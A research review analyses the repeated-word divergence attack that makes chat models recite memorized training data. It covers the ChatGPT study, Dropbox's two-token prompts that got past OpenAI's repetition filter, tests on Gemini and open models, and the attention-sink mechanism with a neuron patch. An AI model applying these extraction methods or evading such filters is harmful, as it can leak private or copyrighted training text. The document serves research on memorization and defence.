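This is the most informative result in the study because it rules out several simple explanations. One is that the model has a small, constant chance of stopping at each repeat. If so, the probability of another repeat would stay level, but it drops sharply over a fairly short stretch. Something in the model's state must therefore change as the repeats accumulate.

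The length of the text can't be the cause, because the model handles several thousand repeats of a two-token word, which make a text many times longer than 250 repeats of a one-token word. The unfamiliarity of endless repetition isn't a sufficient explanation either, since endlessly repeating a two-token word is just as unlike normal training text.

When a one-token word is repeated, all the tokens in the run are identical, so attention averages more and more copies of the same thing. Gu and colleagues' proof that repeated tokens all come to look like sinks doesn't apply directly, because a prompt to ChatGPT contains other tokens before the repeats. The proof still suggests a possible explanation, and the circuit that Yona and colleagues describe in open models builds on the same observation.

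However, the steep fall appeared in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, while the recited text came from ChatGPT. A common cause is likely because both models respond differently to one-token words than to longer ones, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure the same curve in ChatGPT.

### Why some words produce more than others

Even among one-token words, asking for "company" yielded over 164 times as much memorized text as asking for "know". The ratio isn't precise, because "know" yielded so little that a few more strings would have changed it a lot. But many words fell between these extremes, so one or two odd cases don't explain the variation.

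Nasr and colleagues trace the variation between words to two causes. Some words make ChatGPT diverge less often, and some lead to less memorized text even when it does diverge. An attention-sink explanation, in which a circuit responds to repetition, could explain why a model stops repeating, and perhaps why it does so more readily with some words. It doesn't by itself explain why the model then recites more memorized text after some words than after others.

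The repeated word also influences the subject of the text that follows. The passages from novels and the complete poems came from prompts with the words "book" and "poem", and sexual content was more common after words with a sexual meaning. In the published transcript, the text after "book" consists of book reviews.

This result is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of the earlier text. If a long repetition acted exactly like the end-of-text token to which the researchers compare it, the model would write about books no more often after "book" than after "company". Either some information about the repeated word survives, or the model treats the latest repeat as the first word of a new document. In the second case, the word should affect the topic, but the earlier instruction should not.

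An experiment at Dropbox fits the second possibility. Breitenbach and Wood report that in October 2023, the engineers placed thousands of copies of a single-token word between two questions in a prompt to a version of GPT-3.5. The model did not respond to the first question and repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit. The first question was also about 16,000 tokens from the end of the prompt, so distance alone might explain why it had no effect. A comparison with ordinary text of the same length would have helped distinguish the effect of repetition from that of distance.

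A model can diverge without being told to repeat a word forever. Nasr and colleagues observed this, often after fewer than 200 repeats, and the Dropbox engineers put all of their repeats in the prompt. The cause therefore seems to be how the model processes a run of identical tokens, whether the user or the model wrote them.

### OpenAI's filters and Dropbox's two-token phrases

According to Breitenbach and Wood, OpenAI responded around the time the study came out by rejecting any prompt that repeated a single token many times. The announcement of the study had already described such a filter as a patch for one exploit. It identified the vulnerability as language models' memorization of training data and their ability to diverge, neither of which the filter changes. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues confirm that the original method no longer works but add that the general problem of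 divergence remains.

The Dropbox engineers soon found that the filter covered only single tokens. In January 2024 they sent GPT-3.5 a prompt containing only a two-token string, repeated about 2,000 times. The model answered with text from the documentation of a small programming tool. When they sent GPT-4 a different two-token phrase repeated 12,000 times, it returned a passage from the Book of Genesis. Breitenbach and Wood present both results as divergence and as extraction of training data. If they are right, the finding that longer words never cause divergence is wrong.

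By the standard of the ChatGPT study, neither output counts as verbatim memorization. The GPT-3.5 output matched the documentation in four separate stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, with small differences in between. Breitenbach and Wood count more than 100 matching tokens in total, but the longest stretch is shorter than the required 50. The passage from Genesis closely resembled one modern translation without matching it exactly, and it didn't appear every time. GPT-3.5 probably had memorized much of the documentation, since 43 tokens in a row are more than the 25 that Nasr and colleagues found to occur by accident. But the repeated string contained the tool's name, so an ordinary request about the tool might have produced similar sentences.

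It is also doubtful that the models diverged. In the 2025 version, a model diverges if it first performs a repetitive task correctly and then departs from it while continuing to write. The Dropbox prompts contained no task. When a chat model receives a tool's name 2,000 times and no question, describing the tool is a reasonable response. Genesis is a stranger response, but that prompt also contained no instruction for the model to abandon.

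When the engineers did ask GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it repeated the phrase correctly for more than 10,700 tokens, until the connection timed out after ten minutes. This is what the original finding predicts, so the Dropbox tests contradict the one-token result much less than they first appear to. They show that a very long prompt repeating a two-token phrase can make a chat model produce odd and partly memorized text, but they don't show a model copying such a phrase and then suddenly stopping.

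Dropbox reported its results to OpenAI on January 24, 2024. OpenAI confirmed that both were cases of training-data extraction. Its confirmation is some evidence because OpenAI can check its own training data, but Breitenbach and Wood don't say how it confirmed them. By January 29, OpenAI's filter also rejected repeated phrases of several tokens. OpenAI also set a time limit for long-running requests but did not confirm that such requests were a security flaw.

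Such filters make it harder to learn whether newer models still have the weakness. If a service rejects the prompt, the model never processes the repeated tokens, so the test measures only the filter. Most of the evidence about later production models comes from Google's tests of its own models.

### Tests on Gemini and other models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues knew of no production model other than ChatGPT on which their method worked. The 2025 version of their paper adds a test of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's latest publicly available model. The model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. In those cases, 0.35% of the tokens it wrote were copied from training data, and they came from 23 different documents. The test cost $113, or about five dollars per document.

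ChatGPT therefore recited roughly ten times as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro. After diverging, Gemini recited about as much as base models do without diverging. When Nasr and colleagues gave open base models five tokens from Wikipedia, such copies made up 0.22% of GPT-Neo 6B's output and 0.55% of the larger Pythia's.

Google repeated the test on its next models and reported the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It sent 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 single-token characters. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged in about 69% of cases and the Gemini 2.5 models in about 59%. Google classified roughly 0.2% of the resulting text as memorized. It reported finding no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorized, whereas the ChatGPT study had found some in about a sixth of the outputs it examined.

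Divergence was thus no rarer in Gemini 2.5 than in Gemini 1.5 Pro, although recitation stayed very rare. Google's use of single characters could have affected the result, since the choice of word made such a difference in ChatGPT. But characters aren't consistently worse triggers than words. In the chart of ChatGPT's results, the letters "b" and "j" are among the most productive tokens tested, and "t" and "u" are among the least.

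All 12 open models in the 2025 version also diverged, but at very different rates. OPT-1.3B diverged in 32.3% of cases and the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B in 85.3%, so size doesn't determine the rate. The open models recited training data much less often than ChatGPT. The two Pythia models did so in less than 0.05% of cases, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in less than 0.14%.

The divergence rates are hard to interpret because the definition also covers harmless behavior. A chatbot that repeats a word a hundred times and then remarks that it could go on forever has departed from its task and continued to write, so it counts as divergent, just like one that suddenly begins a book review. *Retracing the Past* (2025) uses a similarly broad definition, which requires only that the model stop repeating the word. By that measure, 78% of its repetition prompts led to divergence. The paper still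 calls the method unreliable, and it separates outputs that match training data from divergent outputs that don't. Neither kind of count shows how often a model stopped repeating because of the abrupt collapse seen in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Measuring that would require the probability of each further repeat, which the published tests on Gemini don't include.

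## Why Llama-2 treats a repeated word as the start of a text

Researchers outside OpenAI can't examine ChatGPT's neurons, but several openly published models also diverge when told to repeat a word. Yona and colleagues looked for the cause in four of these models, mainly Llama-2-7B. They proved that, after enough repeats, the last repeated token has almost the same hidden state as it would if it were the entire text. They also found that the neurons that make the first token an attention sink respond to the repeated tokens too.

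### A long run of one token resembles that token alone

The theorem concerns a text that starts with a fixed prefix of *k* tokens, such as a BOS token and an instruction, and continues with *n* copies of one token. As *n* grows, the hidden state of the last copy converges to the hidden state the same token has when it is the only token in the text.

For one layer the proof takes only a few lines. To keep it short, Yona and colleagues leave out the value matrix and normalization, so each token passes on its own vector. The lone token can attend only to itself, and attention returns its vector *v*. The last copy in the long text gives some weight to each prefix token and the rest to the copies. Since all the copies have the same vector, it makes no difference how the weight is split among them. Together they contribute $(1-A)\,v$, where *A* is the total weight on the prefix. The two attention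 outputs therefore differ by

$$\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j v_j + (1-A)\,v - v \;=\; \sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j\,(v_j - v), \qquad A=\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j .$$

The copies contribute nothing to this expression, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the prefix. If every vector has length at most *r*, each difference $v_j - v$ has length at most 2*r*, so the whole expression has length at most 2*rA*.

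The remaining step is to show that *A* shrinks, and for this the proof relies on a result that Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores are never more than δ apart, the numerator of a softmax weight is at most $e^{\delta}$ times the smallest term in the denominator, and the denominator has more than *n* terms. No single weight can then exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, which gives

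$$\lVert \text{difference} \rVert \;\le\; 2rA \;\le\; \frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

None of *r*, *k* and δ depends on the number of repeats, so the difference falls to zero at least as fast as 1/*n*. Veličković and colleagues show that δ has a fixed upper limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary. The feed-forward layer can enlarge a small difference by at most a constant factor, so the whole layer's output also converges.

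### How many repeats it takes

The proof concerns ever longer runs of a repeated token, but Llama-2 was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. Whether the theorem matters at that length depends on the attention scores.

If the prefix has five tokens and every token gets the same score, the prefix has 5/55, or 9%, of the attention weight after 50 repeats and 5/1,005, or 0.5%, after 1,000. By then, the last repeat receives almost nothing except copies of its own vector.

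If one prefix token is a sink with a score 8 higher than the others, its exponential is 2,981 times as large as that of a repeated token. After 1,000 repeats it still has 2,981/3,981, or about 75%, of the attention weight, and its share falls below 1% only after about 295,000 repeats. With five prefix tokens and δ = 8, the bound in the proof is too loose to be useful until the run reaches about 15,000 tokens, because until then it is above 2*r*, the most that two vectors of length *r* can differ.

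A gap of 8 is realistic. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a file of computer code about 4,000 tokens long and measured δ in every head. δ averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. At a gap of 5.8, a sink would keep 25% of the weight after 1,000 repeats. At 14.8, its share would not fall to half until after more than two million repeats.

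### Why the first layer matters

A run of practical length therefore can't displace a strong sink. But the first layer doesn't have a strong sink yet. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations that give the first token its unusual key don't appear until the second layer, and Gu and colleagues found weaker sinks in the early layers of the model families they examined. The attention weights in the first layer should be closer to those in the example with equal scores, where the prefix fades quickly.

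If the first layer wrongly gives a repeated token the same state as a lone token, the second layer turns it into a sink too. In later layers, the real sink then loses its advantage of 8 over hundreds of repeated tokens, because their keys attract attention just as strongly.

Yona and colleagues checked the first step in Llama-2. They computed the first attention layer's output for a single token without a BOS token, then for the same token repeated up to 500 times after a BOS token and a short prefix. The distance between the two outputs shrank clearly within 500 repeats for all four tokens they tried, including "cat" and "the".

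The theorem also covers models with many layers, but the published proof of that part has a gap. In moving from one layer to the next, it assumes that the output at the last token depends only on that token's own state. The output also depends on the early repeats, which don't converge, because the tenth repeat has only nine before it however long the run becomes. The theorem still holds because the weight on any fixed number of early tokens shrinks as the run gets longer, but convergence is slower. In the first layer, the *m*th repeat differs from a lone token by at most a constant times 1/*m*. Averaging 1/*m* over a run of *n* repeats gives roughly (ln *n*)/*n*, and each further layer can multiply the bound by another $e^{\delta}$. For the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, the theorem gives the limit of the states but no useful estimate of how long a run must be to get close to it. The practical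 case depends on the first layer and on what the second does with its output.

### How the first layer recognizes the first token

With rotary encoding, a model has to detect the first token indirectly. Yona and colleagues found that in the first layer of Llama-2, a token's query and key are nearly at right angles. Each token therefore has a low attention score with itself and attends more to other tokens when it can. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value, which rarely happens for later tokens in ordinary text.

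After the first attention layer, a flat boundary can separate the states of first tokens from those of later tokens. One neuron in the next feed-forward layer separated them perfectly in the researchers' data.

This circuit detects a token that can attend only to itself or identical tokens. In ordinary text, only the first token meets that description. The last of a thousand identical tokens nearly does too, because the few different tokens in the prefix receive almost no attention. The full stops that become sinks in Llama-2 fit the same pattern, since they attend strongly to themselves in early layers.

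The preference for other tokens should delay the failure. If the five prefix tokens each score 3 higher than each copy of the repeated token, they still have 9% of the attention weight after 1,000 repeats. With equal scores, their share would fall to 9% after 50 repeats.

### Sink neurons

To find the neurons that amplify the mark, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by the length of the vector each one adds to the BOS token's hidden state. They set the top candidates to zero and kept those whose removal greatly reduced the large hidden states of repeated tokens. Each model had one or two such sink neurons in an early layer. The table gives each neuron's index within its layer and roughly how many repeats turned a token into a sink.

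| Model | Repeats needed | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | third | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | second | 7890, 10411 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | second | 7310, 8572 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | second | 198, 2427 |

The norm of a repeated token's hidden state grows with the number of repeats until it approaches that of the BOS token. Accordingly, when Llama-2 processes a long run of "the", the repeated tokens receive about as much attention in later layers as the first token does in a normal sentence.

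Ablation gives the strongest evidence for the circuit. Yona and colleagues prompted Llama-2 with each of six tokens repeated 1,200 times and set the sink neurons to zero. The norms of the hidden states fell sharply for both the BOS token and the repeated tokens, and ablation had a similar effect in the other three models. The same few neurons therefore produce the real sink and the false ones. The researchers did not measure whether ablation changed the text that the models went on to write.

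Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a different method, analyzing the weights of the feed-forward layers, and also identified the second layer in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The squared response they found there could help explain why repetition fails rather suddenly. As the state of a repeated token drifts toward that of a lone token, the neuron's output grows faster than the state's match with the direction that triggers it.

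Yona and colleagues don't explain why Llama-3 needs almost nine times as many repeats as LLaMA-1. The cause could be quite small, because in a softmax the number of repeats needed to reduce the prefix to a given share grows exponentially with the prefix's score advantage. A difference of 2.2 in that advantage would cover the entire range in the table. Llama-3's first layer may simply give other tokens a slightly larger advantage over the repeated one. If so, Llama-3 has the same weakness, but it takes more repeats to trigger.

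### From false sinks to unrelated text

If the hidden state of the last repeat were exactly the same as for the word alone, Llama-2 would continue as if "poem" were the whole text, with no instruction before it. Many of its training texts started with a more or less random word, so it would write whatever plausibly follows "poem". This is consistent with the book reviews that ChatGPT produced after repeating "book".

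The sink circuit could have a similar effect well before the states fully converge. Once the last repeat has massive activations, normalization shrinks almost everything else in its hidden state, including any information from the instruction. Other heads could still attend to the instruction, but it would get less of their attention as the number of sinks grows. If an instruction token gets the same attention score as each sink, it receives half of their combined weight when there is one sink and about 0.1% when there are a thousand.

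The last step, from false sinks to unrelated text, has the least evidence. Yona and colleagues show that repeated tokens become sinks and that models diverge, but they don't report whether the two happen after the same number of repeats. In their Pythia-12B example, the model switched to writing about 3D printing after only 50 repeats of "as", far fewer than any threshold in the table. They give no threshold for Pythia, so it may form false sinks unusually early, or it may have stopped repeating for another reason.

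### Why a two-token word should be safe

Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT diverged only when the repeated word was a single token. Yona and colleagues don't discuss this result, but an explanation follows fairly directly from their proof.

Suppose a word consists of two tokens, A and B, so that the repeated text reads A B A B and so on. If the attention scores are equal, the last B receives an even mixture of the two vectors, $(v_A+v_B)/2$, whereas a lone B would receive $v_B$. These results differ by half the distance between $v_A$ and $v_B$, and further repeats don't reduce the difference. It is larger in a head where B gives other tokens higher scores than itself. If A's score is higher by 3, about 95% of the weight goes to A. Because the first layer can always attend to a different token, it shouldn't mark B as the first token, however long the run becomes.

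The theory can explain the one-token result even though Yona and colleagues didn't design it to, which counts in its favor. This explanation is still only an inference. A direct test would be to repeat two-token words in Llama-2 and measure whether their hidden states grow.

The theory also predicts that Llama-2 can falsely mark a token as first without any exact repetition. The output of a single head is often enough to mark a token as first, and the responsible head differs between tokens, which divides the vocabulary into groups. Yona and colleagues found that different tokens from the same group can set off the false marking. In two pairs of such tokens, the hidden states of the first tokens had lengths of 18.4 and 19.0, and those of the second tokens had lengths of 16.5 and 14.3. All four were far longer than those of ordinary tokens at that point in the model.

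A filter that only looks for repeated tokens would miss such a text. The result also suggests that a two-token word could break repetition if both its tokens belonged to the same group. Such words would be rare if there are many groups, so a study of 40 words could easily include none. However, the evidence is limited to long hidden states in very short inputs. Yona and colleagues didn't measure how often such texts make a model diverge, and they saw this first-layer behavior only in Llama-2.

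### Words that never form sinks

Some single tokens don't behave as the theory predicts either. In Llama-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't produce sinks. All three were among the six tokens in the ablation experiment, so the exceptions may not be rare. Yona and colleagues conclude that other factors must be involved but don't name any.

Slow convergence is a plausible explanation for why three of the six tokens didn't become sinks. The head that marks "dust" may give the prefix such an advantage that 1,200 repeats are too few to overcome it, in which case a longer run would eventually produce a sink. It is less likely that these tokens wouldn't become sinks even in first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that all but 113 of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 tokens develop massive activations there, and three of six tokens would be unlikely to fall in so small a group by chance.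 Differences in how quickly tokens converge could also explain why some words made ChatGPT diverge more often than others.

### Models that number their positions

The theorem applies only if position encoding affects just the queries and keys, as rotary encoding does. It does not apply to GPT-2, where learned position vectors make repeated tokens differ before they enter the first layer.

Gu and colleagues provide an independent check. They tested models on texts made of one repeated token with no prefix, and found no sink on the first token in Llama-2, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. In GPT-2 XL, 62% of heads still had a sink there, compared with 77% on normal text, apparently because the model can still identify the first token by its position vector.

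This matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-3.5 encodes position. If it uses learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does, the theorem doesn't cover it, and its failure might resemble Llama-2's partly by accident. The OPT models also learn a vector for each position, and they still diverge. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, however, OPT-1.3B diverged much less often than the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B, which uses rotary encoding. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the two models also differ in training data and other respects, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

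Whether a model forms false sinks should also depend on how the BOS token is used in training. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues trained several small models, and the one whose training texts always began with a BOS token formed almost no sinks when that token was missing. A lone ordinary word isn't a sink in such a model, so a run that converges to a lone word shouldn't produce false sinks either. If this inference is correct, developers could prevent false sinks by starting every training text with a BOS token, though the model would then depend heavily on that token.

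### Patching the sink neuron

Setting the sink neurons to zero isn't practical, because it also removes the real sink at the first token. Yona and colleagues instead wrote a patch that blocks these neurons only at later tokens.

In Llama-2, the patch changes neuron 7890 in the second layer. This neuron multiplies two numbers, each computed from the hidden state, and the patch overwrites one of them. As the model processes the prompt, the patch copies that number from the second token, which normally isn't a sink, to every later token. It then uses the same number for each token the model generates. With one factor fixed at an ordinary level, the neuron can no longer produce its squared response to repeated tokens.

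The patch would fail if the second token were itself a sink. This could happen in a text that has no BOS token and starts with the repeated word, because its first two tokens would have identical states. The patch would then copy the sink's value to the rest of the text. A BOS token at the start should prevent this, because the second token can then attend to a token different from itself.

To check for side effects, the researchers ran three patched models on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

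| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama-2, whose average rose by 0.2 points. Mistral scored slightly lower on all five tests, by an average of 0.7 points, which looks less like chance. The patch prevents the neuron from creating any sink after the first token, including those that normally form on full stops and words of little meaning. Mistral may partly rely on these later sinks. Llama-2-7B also forms them, on the first full stop or line break, but it evidently performed as well without them on these tests. Most of the test questions are short, however, and the effect on long texts could be larger.

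The evidence that the patch restores repetition consists of examples. For LLaMA-1, Yona and colleagues show the output for the words "poem" and "company" with and without the patch. They don't report how many words they tried, how long the patched models kept repeating, or how often the patch worked. This is the most important gap in the study, because the patch experiment is the most direct test of whether false sinks cause divergence. It is the only one in which they change the sink neurons and then examine the generated text. Nasr and colleagues measured the probability of another repeat over several thousand tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The same measurement with and without the patch would make the test convincing.

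### Losing count without a sink

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, had already explained why long repetitions cause errors, without referring to sinks. They compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token one more time. As the text gets longer, the final hidden states of the two versions become arbitrarily close. Computers store these states with limited precision, so at some length rounding removes the difference and the model must respond to both texts in the same way.

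The earlier example with equal scores shows how soon this can happen. With a five-token prefix, going from 50 to 51 repeats lowers the prefix's weight from 5/55 to 5/56, a change of 0.0016. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighboring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding can easily erase a change of 0.0016 in such a number.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the digits in a sequence of 1s. After about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the final state by barely more than the limit of numerical precision. With random digits, the sequence had to be longer before the change became this small. When they asked the model to copy a sequence of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit was enough to keep the states well apart.

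They also gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones with a single zero at the end and asked for the last digit. By about 300 digits, the model had begun to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and it had to give the first digit. According to their analysis, information from an early token can reach the final state by many paths through the tokens in between, whereas information from the last token has only one path. Replacing the ones with alternating ones and zeros also helped.

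These failures don't require a sink circuit. The researchers saw the same convergence in an untrained one-layer model with randomly drawn queries, keys and values, using every position encoding they tried. Such a model has no sink neurons and has never learned to treat its first token differently.

The proof by Barbero and colleagues assumes that the influence of position fades with distance, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for rotary encoding. For a run of one repeated token, the theorem of Yona and colleagues makes that assumption unnecessary, because all the repeats pass on the same vector and it doesn't matter how position shifts the weight among them. If runs of *n* and *n* + 1 tokens both converge to the lone token, they also converge to each other, so the two results are compatible. Barbero also co-wrote the preprint by Yona and colleagues.

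Indistinguishable states explain why a model can't count repeats and stop after exactly 500, but they don't fully explain divergence. If repeats 300 and 301 leave the model in the same state, it makes the same prediction after both, so its chance of stopping would stay constant. That doesn't fit the sudden collapse in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

A collapse requires the state to keep changing. The state can do so even if each step is too small to notice, because the model computes every state from the whole text and the steps add up over hundreds of repeats. Yona and colleagues identify where this drift leads, which Barbero, Banino and colleagues don't, and they also identify neurons that respond strongly once the state has moved far enough. The sink circuit is therefore the better explanation of a sudden failure, at least in models with rotary encoding.

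Testing a patched model could show which account is right, because the patch blocks the sink neuron but doesn't stop the prefix from losing its weight. The model should keep repeating the word for thousands of tokens if false sinks cause the failure, but should still stop if the prefix's loss of weight is enough to cause it. The published examples favor the first account, but Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their patch doesn't fully remove the weakness that Barbero, Banino and colleagues describe.

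Llama-2 also allows a simpler test without a patch. The model forms sinks when it reads long runs of "the" but not of "dust". If false sinks cause the failure to keep repeating a word, the model should fail with "the" and succeed with "dust" at the same length. Yona and colleagues compared the hidden states for such words but didn't report whether the model's ability to repeat them also differed.

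## When a diverging model recites its training data

The sink circuit may explain why a model stops repeating a word, but it doesn't determine what the model writes next. Most of that text is new, and only a small part is copied from training data. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the route from attention sinks to leaked training data "remains unclear". An explanation has to show why the model sometimes recites training data but usually doesn't.

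### Repetition as an accidental document boundary

Nasr and colleagues hypothesize that a long run of one word resets the model much as an end-of-text token does. ChatGPT would then lose both the user's request and the chat format, and start a new document as a base model would. Base models recite a little of their training data whenever they write freely, so ChatGPT would too.

The researchers looked for this effect in LLaMA 7B, from the first generation of Meta's models, because they could inspect its internal vectors. They gave it one token repeated many times and took the query of each repeat in the last attention layer. They then compared it with the query of the BOS token, which they treat as LLaMA's counterpart to OpenAI's end-of-text token. Their measure was cosine similarity,

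$$\cos(q,q') = \frac{q \cdot q'}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert q' \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. As the repeats accumulated, their queries quickly approached that of the BOS token. In ordinary text sampled from the model, they didn't.

Nasr and colleagues infer that the model makes similar predictions after many repeats as after a BOS token. This goes further than their measurement of last-layer queries, because a query is only one projection of the hidden state, which still has to pass through the rest of that layer. Comparing next-token probabilities would have tested the inference directly.

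According to the theorem of Yona and colleagues, the representation of a long run of one word converges to that of the word standing alone, not to that of the BOS token. Both occur at the start of a text, but they are likely to be followed by different text. The book reviews that ChatGPT wrote after repeating "book" fit the lone word better than the BOS token.

A bigger problem is that LLaMA 7B, in which the researchers observed the supposed cause of recitation, diverged without reciting any training data. The model has memorized text, because 0.294% of its output was copied when they prompted it with five tokens from Wikipedia. If repetition had returned it to the start of a document, we would expect roughly the same rate. But at that rate, 100,000 tokens of output contain at most about six copied passages of 50 tokens, so a small sample could easily contain none.

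ChatGPT's rate in the repetition experiment, about 3%, is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, since copies made up 1 to 5% of the output in the earlier work on models that received no prompt. With Wikipedia prompts, only 0.852% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's output was copied, but this doesn't necessarily mean that repetition does more than restore the behavior of a base model. A Wikipedia prompt steers the model toward one kind of text, whereas a model at the start of an empty document can write anything.

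The hypothesis also implies that the amount of recited text depends mainly on how much a model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times over. They tested models that other researchers had trained with different numbers of passes over parts of a collection of web text, and extracted more from those trained with more passes. Such repetition would help explain why ChatGPT recited so much more than Gemini or the open models, even if their attention sinks work the same way. This remains a guess because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained ChatGPT.

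### What a chat model writes from an end-of-text token

The hypothesis assumes that a chat model returns to ordinary web text when it starts a new document. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this. They studied OLMo 2 13B, a chat model whose developers published its training data, including the example conversations that taught it to act as an assistant. They generated 1,000 texts from it, prompting with only the end-of-text token. For each text, they used a separate model to find the closest match in meaning among the example conversations. Matches with nearly identical meanings score close to 1.

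The best match scored 0.857 on average, and 0.892 when the prompt also contained the marker that opens the user's turn. The end-of-text token alone thus produced text almost as similar to the example conversations as the opening of the chat format did. One reason may be that OLMo's chat format begins with an end-of-text token, so the token preceded conversations as well as web pages in the training data.

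If ChatGPT is similar, a reset might make it imitate a training conversation as easily as recite a novel or a software license. Nasr and colleagues would not have counted such text as memorized, because they compared the output only with public collections.

The study bears only indirectly on divergence, however, because it didn't test repetition. The score of 0.857 is also hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary web text would score, and it is well below the 0.95 that the researchers required to count a text as memorized in meaning. They found hardly any near-exact copies in texts that began with the chat opening.

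### The same passages in a chat model and an instruct model

Nasr and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT would recite the same passages without the repeated-word prompt. They took the 1,000 longest passages it had recited, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and let it continue. It produced the exact ending in only 3.5% of cases and got at most about five tokens wrong in another 4%.

ChatGPT had already written every one of these passages word for word, so it had memorized them, but an ordinary request didn't elicit them. Given the same openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which has no chat format, completed 75% of them exactly and 84% with at most five words wrong.

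The researchers conclude that the passages come from pretraining, since both models have memorized them even though OpenAI probably trained the two differently afterward. This is very likely right, but the method was biased toward this conclusion. The researchers counted a passage as memorized only if it appeared in a public collection of mostly web text, so they could hardly have detected memorized text from OpenAI's private training conversations.

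The result is stronger evidence that further training hides memorized text without erasing it. The 75% is probably too high for memorized passages in general, because the longest passages include standard texts, such as terms of service, that appear on many websites. A long opening also helps the model recognize the passage. But neither point explains the gap between the two models, because both received the same openings.

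Repetition therefore isn't the source of the recited text, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct didn't need it to recite. In ChatGPT, repetition seems to remove the chat behavior that normally keeps memorized text from appearing. If so, other ways of removing that behavior should also work. The 2025 version of Nasr and colleagues' study describes two methods that undo a model's training as an assistant. One uses repetition, and the other, further training, also made production models recite. However, some of that further training used memorized text, which may itself have encouraged recitation.

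A base model also needs a suitable prompt to recite a given passage. Nasr and colleagues had a list of training passages that GPT-Neo 6B could complete when given their beginnings, but only about 36% of them appeared in the several hundred billion tokens it generated from short Wikipedia prompts. This makes it less surprising that "company" drew much more memorized text from ChatGPT than "know" did. Even if both words cause the same reset, they are different prompts, and memorized passages may be easier to reach from one than from the other.

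### Uncertainty before the recited text

*Retracing the Past* looks for a sign that distinguishes a model about to recite from one that merely diverges. It proposes entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives each possible token *u* a probability $p_u$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_u p_u \log_2 p_u ,$$

measured in bits. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0 bits. If it is choosing among four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 2 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of choices. For Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits. Unlike perplexity, entropy doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

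The researchers gave Llama-2-70B 500 prompts that asked it to repeat a word forever and already contained the word 50 times. The model diverged in 78% of cases. They show the entropy for three of the prompts. The model kept repeating "dictionary", but with "Debug" it diverged into meaningless text, and with the euro sign it eventually recited the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd". Its entropy was high for a sustained stretch just before the psalm. According to the paper, entropy sometimes rises in the other outcomes too, but usually not as high or for as long.

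The psalm may be the only verbatim recitation in this experiment. In the paper's main comparison, repetition prompts made Llama-2-70B output verbatim training text in one of 500 attempts (0.2%). If this experiment used the same 500 prompts, only one of about 390 divergences included a recitation, and one example is not enough to tell what usually precedes a recitation.

We should also expect some rise in entropy whenever a model stops repeating. If the model gives another repeat a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 other tokens, its entropy is about 1.5 bits. If the probability of another repeat falls to 0.1%, with the rest still spread evenly over those tokens, the entropy rises to about 10 bits. The end-of-text hypothesis also predicts a rise, because the first words of an unknown document are hard to guess. We therefore can't tell from a spike before recited text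 whether uncertainty causes the recitation or just accompanies the reset.

### Recitation without repetition

The paper's stronger evidence comes from prompts that don't repeat a word. The researchers selected inputs that kept the model's entropy high and compared them with simpler prompts, including 20 tokens drawn at random. The table gives the percentage of 500 outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

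| Prompt | LLaMA-1-65B | Llama-2-70B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Repeated end-of-sequence token | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 20 random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Inputs selected for high entropy | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

(These are percentages of outputs, while Nasr and colleagues mostly count tokens. The results are compatible, since they found that 0.789% of LLaMA-1-65B's tokens were copied with Wikipedia prompts. A single 50-token copy in 7% of outputs of about 500 tokens would come to 0.7%.)

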